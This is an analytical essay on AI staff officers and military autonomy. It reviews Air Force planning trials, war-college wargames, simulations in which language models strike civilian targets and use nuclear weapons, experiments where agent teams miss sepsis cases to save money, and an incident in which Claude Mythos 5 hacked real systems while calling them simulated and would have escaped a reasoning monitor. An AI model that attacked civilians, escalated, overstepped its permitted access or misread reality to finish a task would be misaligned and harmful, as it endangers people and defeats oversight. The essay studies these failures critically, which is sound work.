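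Fighting each engagement faster does most to win a campaign when the campaign repeats the same short engagement. The clearest case is a city under drone attack every night, because it may lose a power station or a block of flats each time an interception comes too late, and the defenders face the same problem the next evening. Speed helps much less when the enemy can disperse, dig in or change its aims between strikes.

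## Trials of AI doing the work of a military staff

In a trial in Las Vegas in September 2025, the US Air Force gave software and human crews the same battle-planning problems. The software produced plans in under a minute, and the Air Force rated 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable. The crews took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were rated viable. This is the most striking published evidence that AI could do part of a staff officer's job. It is relevant to the weak reading of Petraeus's forecast, in which agents do only staff work. AI did much worse in trials at the US Army War College, partly because the planners there used a general chatbot.

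### The Air Force sprints

The experiment was the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, developers build tools for one part of managing an air battle, and military crews try them in simulated operations. Six companies and a team from the Air Force's battle laboratory built tools for DASH 3, and the crews came from the United States, Canada and Britain. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the problems included planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft from a damaged base, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

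The figures come from Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the project, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article from an Air Force public affairs office. Richards and Arrington (2026) explain in *The Machine Staff*, a War on the Rocks essay, that a viable plan was essentially one that could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. The Air Force rated the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense says who the raters were or whether they knew which plans came from software. If they did know, their hopes for the project could have affected the scores.

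The comparison is also lopsided because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Henley gives no scores for the other tools, and some may have done much worse. The reported speeds don't quite match either. Ohlund called the software "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods, but cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent leaves nearly two minutes, not under one.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers, with the probability that each would defeat a given target. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the company behind the 97 per cent tool "had normalized all the data" (put it into a consistent format), adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. People did this staff work before the timing began. If it took one engineer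 eight hours, the tool would have to save 18 minutes on each of 27 plans to make up that time. A force at war might need that many plans in a day, so the preparation could still be worthwhile, provided that the data stayed current.

Ohlund acknowledged that his team had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training, given them an hour and put them under stress. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and cyber operations. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the systems and data they knew. An experienced staff with specialists from each service would probably have done better than 48 per cent.

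On the other hand, people in wars also face unfamiliar problems while tired. Many of the crews' mistakes came from forgetting or misremembering the briefing, while the best tools retained all of it. Remembering the whole briefing is an advantage for an AI staff officer, like the stamina Petraeus emphasises. But Ohlund said that none of the company tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

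The previous sprint, DASH 2, which involved matching weapons to targets, had less favorable results on quality. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human crews wrote three in 16 minutes. The software was therefore about 400 times faster per plan. In DASH 1, the Air Force had claimed only a sevenfold gain in speed, with no more mistakes than people made.

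But some of the plans in DASH 2 wouldn't have worked. In The War Zone's article *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project, gave the example of a plan that pairs an infrared-guided weapon with a target without allowing for cloud. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, that the software made errors about as often as humans did. He added that a single fix to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

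Checking for errors like the cloud mistake uses up some of the time the software saves. If an officer needs two minutes per plan, checking ten plans takes 20 minutes, longer than the crews took to write three of their own. Two of the tools in DASH 2 each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. They ranked their solutions, so nobody had to read them all, but software that leaves cloud out of its plans will also leave it out of its rankings.

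DASH 3 may have done little to test whether the tools would repeat that mistake. Henley reports that the simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce. That is encouraging, but a plan that gets every fact in the briefing right can still use the wrong missile for cloudy weather.

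In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in a larger sprint called MASH. One kind recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of carrying them out, and the last built a plan around the best match. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but completed five or six in that time with the software. The software alone may not explain the whole gain, because the team had also had a week's practice and the developers had been improving the tools. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way but early trends resembled the previous results, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

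Another sprint, in July 2026, was better designed for judging the tools. The researchers compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' software, and the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement partway through. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund describes a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be a harder and more useful test of an AI staff officer. But the Air Force's accounts of the two 2026 sprints give no viability rates, so the 97 per cent figure still comes from one tool in one sprint.

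### What a 97 per cent rate means in practice

A commander who relies on an AI staff officer will act on many plans. If each plan is viable with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ plans are all viable is $p^n$. For ten plans at 97 per cent, that is $0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$. Without human checking, about a quarter of sets of ten plans would contain at least one that couldn't work.

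| Share of plans that are viable | Chance that ten in a row are all viable | Expected bad plans among 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 90 |
| 90% | 35% | 30 |
| 97% | 74% | 9 |
| 99.4% | 94% | 2 |

The 70 and 90 per cent rates are close to those Ohlund gave for the DASH 2 tool before and after its fix. The last row shows the result when a person checks the output of a 97 per cent tool and catches four out of five bad plans.

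These results are a reason to check all plans, whether people or AI write them, rather than to leave planning to people. The crews' plans were viable 48 per cent of the time, and at that rate the chance of ten viable plans in a row is below one in 1,000.

It also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for software. A tool that ignores cloud may produce ten bad plans on an overcast day and still average 97 per cent over a month of mostly clear weather. A commander would probably prefer errors scattered through the month, because an operation could survive one bad plan more easily than ten.

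Linking tools, as in MASH, creates further chances for error. If three linked tools were each right 97 per cent of the time, the chain would be right about 91 per cent of the time. Over all 13 steps of the Air Force's planning model, the figure would be 67 per cent. The real number could be higher, because a later step may catch an earlier mistake, or lower, because nobody has shown that the other steps can reach 97 per cent.

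### The 36 per cent claim

Thunderforge is closer to what Petraeus describes than the sprints are, because it is meant for working headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, runs the programme. Scale AI, an American AI company, supplies agents to Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the system would automate many staff processes, help draft plans and wargame different courses of action.

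In October 2026 Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed a claim from Breaking Defense that planning teams with AI had completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality. Mission analysis is the early step in which a staff establishes what its task requires. The item credited the result to an unnamed "leading defense research organization". It also described a new eBook from Scale AI, and the same figure appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on the news site Defense One. The claim therefore traces back to the company that sells the software. Neither page states who ran the test, how many teams took part or which model they used, so the result can't be assessed.

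Scale AI's page also broadens the claim, applying the 36 per cent to strategic and operational planning time as a whole, while Newsroom America applies it to mission analysis. If mission analysis took 30 per cent of the planning time, finishing it 36 per cent faster would shorten the whole process by only about 11 per cent.

Even if the 36 per cent figure is accurate, the gain is tiny beside a 400-fold one, probably because the figure describes teams of people using AI, who still have to read, argue and brief one another. It may therefore be a better guide than the 400-fold figure to what a headquarters would notice in its first year with AI staff officers. A headquarters that reorganised its work might gain more. War on the Rocks, reporting on planning exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, warned that planning teams designed before generative AI risk making only marginal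 use of powerful tools.

Some military processes are also so long that faster drafting hardly affects them. The American military takes 72 hours to plan each day's air sorties, so saving 18 minutes would shorten the process by less than 0.5 per cent. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that decision-support systems could let the military revisit that timeline, but its evidence is a case study rather than a trial.

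*Agentic Warfare*, a set of policy proposals from Scale AI, concedes that promising pilots have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or procurement. It calls for every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without agents. More trials would also bring the company more business, but the proposal is sensible.

### Results from the war colleges

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, draw on experiments at the Army War College, including one with officers from the theatre army staff at US Army Northern Command. They report that language models couldn't calculate reliably, reason properly about geography, or remember reliably beyond their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A staff officer needs all these abilities to work out, for example, whether a convoy has enough fuel to reach a bridge by dawn and whether another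 unit is already due to cross it.

A wargame on 18 July 2025 showed how such a failure can affect people's decisions. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network, and asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the problem 30 minutes into the game, yet one of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team changed course so late that it nearly lost. Its members had let the first plan they saw shape everything that followed, a habit psychologists call anchoring.

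Another of their examples is weaker. In an exercise about a Chinese cyberattack, neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the facilitator thought they should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf treat this as a sign that models can't go beyond the information they have. But the students missed Taiwan too, and GPT-4o's training data surely contained plenty about it. Asking the model what the policy proposals had left out could have tested the claim. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games anecdotal.

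The War College results seem to contradict DASH 3, where the software handled fuel, timing and routes in under a minute. Much of the difference probably comes from the tools. Donovan's users asked a general language model questions, while the DASH developers wrote software for a particular task and could adapt the data to it. An agent can also use a calculator for arithmetic and mapping software for routes, instead of leaving both to the language model. The War College findings are therefore a good reason not to give a staff only a chatbot, but they are weak evidence against AI staff officers in general.

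GPT-4o was also an old model, released in May 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are far better at calculation and long tasks. The Air Force has not named the companies behind the DASH 3 tools or the models they used. Its 2026 sprints may well have used newer models, but without viability rates, outsiders can't tell how much those models helped. The Pentagon is putting newer models into use. Richards and Arrington note that in August 2026 it added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, to its own AI platform for planning and logistics work.

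Better models won't necessarily end the deference seen in the July game. Players will soon learn to be careful with a machine that is wrong one time in three, but if it is wrong one time in 50, they may stop checking well before its first serious mistake.

In a two-week exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College, a model on Vantage, a data platform, played the headquarters above the staff. Thad Weist, an instructor there, describes the exercise in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Sixty-one students acted as the staff of an infantry division preparing to cross a river. They needed orders and intelligence from a corps, the next level up, but the college had only one person to play it, a medical officer with little experience of targeting. The model supplied daily intelligence updates, damage reports and changes to the plan. When the organisers simulated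 a neighbouring division falling 12 hours behind, the model added two intelligence questions about a possible gap between the units.

This seems a clear success for training, because it gave the students a superior headquarters that the college couldn't otherwise staff. It is much weaker evidence about war, and Weist reports no comparison group. Intelligence and executive summaries grew from three pages at most to an average of 20, which he counts as progress, although he also warns about "voluminous but shallow" products. Twenty pages a day would burden a real division unless somebody else summarised them.

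Weist was most impressed that, by the third day, the model was predicting the enemy's movements five days ahead. But the model had written many of the reports about that enemy, and the instructors had fed its summaries back into the system, so it was partly predicting a scenario it had helped write. A real enemy would not follow that scenario.

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes another experiment at the college that came closer to testing an AI staff officer. It compared a staff of 14 students with two students who used AI agents for mission analysis. The difference in team size makes it hard to isolate the effect of the AI, since two people can agree on a draft much faster than 14. Adding a team of two students without agents would help to separate the two effects, and using several teams of each kind would reduce the chance that one unusually good student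 decided the result.

### Prepared problems and real enemies

In most of the trials, AI produced plans faster and in greater numbers than people did. The findings on quality conflict, and none of the trials shows how well an AI's plans would work against an enemy who adapts.

In DASH 3, the organisers supplied the probability that each missile or jammer would succeed, which is the $p_{ij}$ in the weapon-assignment formula. A real enemy would try to make those probabilities wrong. If the spreadsheet gives each missile a 0.7 chance of destroying a radar, two missiles have a 91 per cent chance. If enemy decoys cut each missile's true chance to 0.4, two missiles have only a 64 per cent chance, but a rater using the old spreadsheet would still call the plan viable.

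A human planner with the same spreadsheet would make the same mistake. An agent with live reports might do better if it spotted the first mention of decoys among thousands of messages. But the published accounts of DASH 3 don't describe a test of that ability, or any attempt to feed the tools false data, as a capable enemy would.

Wargames come closer to this test because someone carries out the plan and faces the results. Donovan's plan looked sound when written but failed within half an hour. A commander could look for such problems by simulating each course of action before choosing one. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, notes that current command platforms lack built-in simulation for doing this during live operations. He is developing such a system for the Army, and his early experiments found practical constraints as well as benefits. For now, a commander may be able to get a plan in under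 a minute but has no comparably quick way to check whether it would work against an enemy.

CSIS took more account of the enemy in its study of AI-enabled staffs, considering how China might disrupt American headquarters with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and long-range strikes. It compared three designs, called Networked, Relational and Adaptive, and judged the Adaptive one the most effective and resilient. It also concluded that smaller, faster staffs generate better options than large traditional ones. Its summary gives no times or error rates to support its ranking of the designs. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, and Matthew Strohmeyer, who co-wrote it, works on agentic warfare at Scale AI. The study is more useful for thinking about how to organise a staff than as evidence that an AI-enabled one would win.

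### The case for smaller staffs, and its cost

If AI staff officers arrive by 2030, commanders will have to decide how many human officers to keep. Richards and Arrington want to use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while leaving largely intact the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. They would start with the running estimate, the constantly updated assessment that each section keeps of its own area, such as fuel or enemy artillery. The Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, already turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds.

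A smaller headquarters can disperse more easily and gives off fewer of the radio signals that help an enemy find it. It may also spend less time coordinating its own work. A scholar and Army reserve officer argues in American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) that staffs have grown so large that adding officers brings diminishing returns.

Richards and Arrington also warn that a headquarters can cut too many staff. Spare people help it survive a broken network link or the loss of a section chief in the middle of a crisis. Losing two officers leaves an intelligence section of ten with eight people, but a section of three with only one. CSIS prefers smaller staffs but also wants people to verify the AI's recommendations and take over if the networks fail, and these aims are hard to reconcile. Three officers can supervise software that does the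 work of ten, but they can't do that work themselves when the software stops, especially if they haven't practised it for years.

How far a staff can safely shrink depends on how often it loses its software and for how long, and none of these trials measured that. Richards and Arrington propose that the Pentagon turn one headquarters into a testbed for different staff designs. A good test would cut the network halfway through an exercise and remove a section chief an hour later, to find out whether the remaining officers could still produce a workable plan.

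## Experiments on how models and their human supervisors judge the use of force

The Air Force's raters judged whether a plan could work, not whether anyone should carry it out. A plan can account for fuel and weather, use the right missiles, and still hit a hospital. The ability to judge whether to carry out a plan matters most under the strong reading of Petraeus's forecast, in which no person approves individual strikes. An AI that only drafts plans needs this ability too, because a tired commander may accept a bad draft. Researchers have tested it mainly by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries.

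### Choosing targets in a simulated air war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air wars to find out what models would attack. Each war lasted 14 turns and involved six anonymous nations, all controlled by the same model. On every turn, each nation chose three actions from a list of 30, and another model summarised the results for the next turn. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets such as airbases, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations, and five on purely civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

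Drinkall tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 30 simulated wars each, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. He counted how often each model chose to attack purely civilian targets, which the law of war forbids, and separately counted attacks on dual-use targets, which can be lawful. He also gave each dual-use or civilian strike an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks of the past decade. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths, one on a refugee camp as 86 and one on a residential area as 221.

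| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars with at least one strike on a civilian target | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian-target strikes per war | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per war | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

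All three models attacked civilian targets, and how often they did so depended much more on the model than on the region. The difference in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant only between Llama and Gemini. The six nations could take 252 actions in a war, so Llama chose a civilian target about once in 73 actions and Gemini about once in 280. Even at Gemini's rate, a human commander who ordered attacks on refugee camps would probably face a court martial.

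The rise in expected deaths is relevant to an AI staff officer because it would work on the same battle for days. A test that stops after one answer would miss this rise. The experiment doesn't establish the cause. The models may have drifted as the record of events grew longer, or they may have responded to a war that had become more violent.

Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. He had no human players for comparison, and the models are old. The list was also unrealistic because it labelled every target correctly. A real network would be more likely to hit a hospital because its software had mistaken the building for a barracks.

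An engineer could prevent the worst choices in the experiment by removing the refugee camp from the list of targets. The limits that Petraeus and Flanagan want commanders to set would have much the same effect. Dual-use strikes are a harder problem, because whether to bomb a railway station depends on who is using it that day. All three models chose dual-use targets about 15 times or more in each war.

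### Escalation in simulated nuclear crises

Most research on whether models escalate has focused on nuclear crises, although Petraeus's remarks about 2030 don't concern nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) recounts two of the first results, both from 2024. Rivera's team found that most models escalated when they governed invented countries, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth's team found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China. Those models are long out of date, but some newer ones have been no less prone to escalate.

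In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated 21 crises between rival nuclear powers led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both sides publicly announced an intention and chose an action without knowing the other's choice. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

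Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents. The list of actions included eight concessions, but no model chose one in more than 300 turns, even when it was losing. The percentages are less certain because they come from few games.

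GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. The finding still matters for a command network, because intercepting drones and hunting mobile launchers always involve deadlines, and officers who had tested GPT-5.2 only on planning problems without them would have thought it cautious.

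Park, Shim and Kim (2026) describe a South Korean design for an automated planner in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. They cite Payne's games as evidence that models can devise strategic responses and assess escalation. The games support that, but the models' skill at reasoning didn't make them restrained. In one game, Claude acknowledged in its private reasoning that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Park and colleagues would leave the final decision to a human commander.

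*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models on a single decision. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons on the last turn of a game, and launching them guarantees victory. In one version, the country is certain to win without using them. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs of that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. The prompt described a board game, told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians.

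Small changes in wording had large effects. When Touchent translated the prompt into Japanese, Sonnet stopped launching. When he added an instruction to the English prompt to do all the reasoning in English, its launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the instruction told it to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. An officer writing standing instructions for an AI staff officer would be unlikely to expect a sentence about language to affect its advice on weapons.

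Sonnet's reasoning also differed between the runs in which it launched and those in which it didn't. In the original English runs, it launched in 1 of the 13 where its reasoning used moral terms and in 11 of the other 17. Touchent can't say whether the moral terms caused the restraint. If they did, mentioning civilians in a commander's intent might make an agent more careful, and this would be easy to test.

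Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Each model answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model had to recommend one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent.

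All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent of them the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

### What simulated choices can show about real ones

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, with very different results.

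| Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Payne's crisis games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne's crisis games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent's single move in English, with victory already certain | 100% of runs |
| The benchmark's expert-written crises | under 2% of answers |

Part of the difference arises because a longer game offers more chances to use a weapon. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using one on each turn would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. That could account for the first row but not for the second or third. GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use evidently depends on the rules, the wording and what counts as winning.

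These figures therefore don't predict how often a model would recommend a reckless attack in a real headquarters, where it would have different instructions, live reports and officers arguing with it. The experiments are better at showing what a model is capable of. If a model bombs a refugee camp in a simulation, a military has good reason to deny it that option in the field. Good behaviour is less informative, because a deadline or an extra sentence in the prompt might have changed it.

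The instability also suggests asking the model more than once. If it would recommend a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a staff that asks once has an 80 per cent chance of missing that recommendation. Asking five times cuts the chance to about 33 per cent, and software can do this in moments. If the answers differ, an officer can tell that the advice is shaky, but not which answer is right.

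### Seeing what is there

The models in these games received their facts in writing, whereas a command network has to extract them from pictures and signals. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models according to their cause. Errors in visual perception accounted for 53 per cent, wrong inferences about things the picture didn't show for 41 per cent, and faulty logic for only 5 per cent. The two most common mistakes were missing a decisive visual cue and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role. These percentages don't show how often the models failed, but they suggest that better planning would do little to stop a network from mistaking a farmer for a soldier.

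Models are also weak at counting. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, accuracy on counting questions ranged from 4.6 to 27.5 per cent, even though Astra came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested. General models are not yet reliable enough for an intelligence officer to use them to count launchers in a photograph and work out how many have left a depot.

People aren't always better than models at spatial judgement. *FlowBench* (2026) included questions about whether one object is within a given distance of another. GPT-6 Astra answered 85.6 per cent of these correctly, against 71.3 per cent for people, although the model and the people answered different sets of questions. Applying Petraeus and Flanagan's rule about targets within 500 metres of a hospital requires the same kind of judgement. People also struggled to update their picture of a scene after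 something moved. When the movement changed which object was nearer, they were right only 54 per cent of the time, and every wrong answer they gave had been correct before the movement.

These tests apply only partly to military use. A program trained to find one type of rocket launcher in thermal images may do far better than a general model, or far worse if the launcher is under a net. The tests are more relevant to an AI staff officer that reviews whatever images arrive. They also weaken the assumption that a human reviewer will catch what the software misses, at least in judging distance.

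### When agents work in teams

Petraeus expects several agents to help one commander and other autonomous systems to form networks, so tests of a single model cover only part of what he forecasts. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of nine agents running on the same model. One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep costs down, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both. In each team, one agent managed the project and the other eight each wrote part of the software.

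The teams were more willing to miss cases to save money. Teams using Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, a news recommender that had to weigh limiting misinformation against gaining page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A military couldn't have predicted how a team would behave from tests of one agent, or counted on a more capable model to solve the problem.

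Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it if they did notice. These three behaviours together statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. In a military version, an agent that works out a depot's coordinates might notice a school next door and treat it as someone else's responsibility, while the agent that assigns the weapon assumes someone has already checked.

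Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best results came when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and one agent had the job of enforcing them, with authority to change any part. In most cases, the teams then went back to behaving roughly like single agents.

The gap probably won't be the same size in military networks, because the experiments used only Claude models and civilian work, but its cause may well be present there too. Targeting involves a similar conflict between two goals, destroying the enemy and sparing civilians, and a network with dozens of agents has many more boundaries between agents' responsibilities. A military that builds such a network would be wise to give one agent, or preferably one officer, the authority to stop a strike proposed by any part of the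 system.

### Mistaking the real world for an exercise

Armed forces often train on the equipment they would use in war, so an AI agent needs to recognise when the targets are real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation.

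Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Separate copies that received the same evidence without the earlier work were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Pursuing the task seems to have distorted the model's reading of the evidence. In a simulated repeat of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer Claude models.

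Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to conduct an attack. A weapons network would have such instructions, so this assessment gives little reassurance about one. However, the models ran without the safeguards that protect released versions, and a military could add its own. Based on the experiment with separate copies, one safeguard could be a second agent that examines the raw sensor reports without seeing the first agent's reasoning. If it disagreed with the first, the system could halt the attack until a person had checked.

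The second agent must not read the first one's explanation. Anthropic tested software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A human supervisor who sees only a recommendation and a fluent justification is in much the same position.

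### How well people check the machine

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in national security, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

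This pattern is worrying for a military that gives thousands of officers a short course on AI staff officers. A day's training might take them from mild distrust to overconfidence, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds rather than training anyone. The participants were members of the public, whereas officers know more about aircraft but may have to judge hundreds of recommendations in a shift, with lives at stake.

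In the Army War College game in July 2025, a player deferred to a flawed plan because the machine had approved it. The game comes closer to a real headquarters, but it shows only that such deference can happen, not how often. Commanders need to know what share of bad recommendations trained officers reject, and how that share changes with the pace of work.

Suppose a network recommends 300 strikes, nine of them on the wrong target. Officers who reject two-thirds of the bad recommendations let three through. If they have grown used to a reliable machine and reject only a third, they let six through. An experiment could measure how many mistakes officers catch by planting known errors among the recommendations and raising the tempo from one decision every five minutes to one every 20 seconds. It should also count the good recommendations that officers reject, because a supervisor who rejected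 everything would catch every mistake but be useless in battle.

Such an experiment would bear on the middle reading of the forecast, in which people keep some authority over a fast network. If officers caught most of the planted mistakes at 20 seconds each, the case for dropping the requirement for their approval would be weak. If they caught almost none, requiring their approval would protect almost nobody, and the military would have to slow the network down or restrict what it may attack.

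### What military testing still lacks

The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for its Agent Network. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether current methods could fulfil such a promise in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which AI agents weaken.

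Tests support only limited conclusions about how a network will behave in the field. Suppose a developer claims that a network never attacks inside a no-strike zone, and cites 1,000 simulated missions without a violation. Even if the missions are independent and realistic, the true violation rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent under the usual statistical rule. At that rate, 300 missions a day would produce nearly one violation a day. More runs would reduce the uncertainty only if the network in the field is the one the developer tested.

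An agent in the field may differ from the one that was tested. If it keeps a memory, it changes as it works, even if nobody updates its software. It may choose sources and tools that the testers never saw, or pass part of its task to agents added after certification. Two agents may each produce a sound plan, but the plans may conflict when a headquarters combines them. Richard and colleagues conclude that test results can then satisfy the official process without showing how the system will behave in the field.

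They think testers can still support narrower claims if some of the newer methods mature. A military could define the missions a system may perform and test it only for those. It could judge the whole sequence of steps that led to an answer, measure how much answers vary between runs, and add software that blocks forbidden actions while the system runs. Some of the evidence would have to come from monitoring the system in service. The evidence would also expire, so a network that passed its tests in March might have to pass them again in June because its memory or tools had changed.

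Richard and colleagues didn't assess whether people can supervise these systems, because that requires experiments with human operators and a stable measure of the system's own performance. They warn that opaque, changing agents make the system harder to understand and leave operators less time to intervene, so an operator's presence does not prove that anyone is overseeing the system.

Narrow claims suit some parts of Petraeus's forecast better than others. Testers can define and repeat the mission of an air-defence network that protects one city with a fixed set of radars and interceptors. An AI staff officer that reads any reports that arrive, chooses its own tools and keeps information from earlier battles is much harder to certify, even if it never fires a weapon.

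## Autonomous drones in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia are testing weapons in combat, whereas armed forces usually test them first. Petraeus has visited Ukraine ten times since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the war there is his main evidence for the forecast. In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, another version of their essay, Petraeus and Flanagan write that autonomous warfare is "already emerging, quietly and inexorably" in eastern Ukraine.

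By late 2026, AI directs individual drones in the war in Ukraine, but AI networks do not direct weapons in the way Petraeus forecast. Software steers many drones into targets that people have chosen, and Russia has some drones that can probably choose their own. People still match most weapons to targets.

Accounts of the war often use "autonomous" loosely. Hvylya's *Ukraine's 13th Brigade Executes First All-Unmanned Offensive* calls the machines in the Kharkiv assault of December 2024 autonomous, although people steered them remotely. An accurate account needs to distinguish five functions.

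| Function | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Works out where the drone is, for example from its camera | Chooses the destination and target |
| Guidance in the last stretch | Steers the drone into the target | Flies the drone there and picks the target |
| Target recognition | Marks likely targets on the pilot's screen | Decides whether to attack |
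| Swarming | Divides tasks among drones that share information | Sets the overall task |
| Selection and attack | Finds, chooses and strikes a target | Launches the drone and sets its search area |

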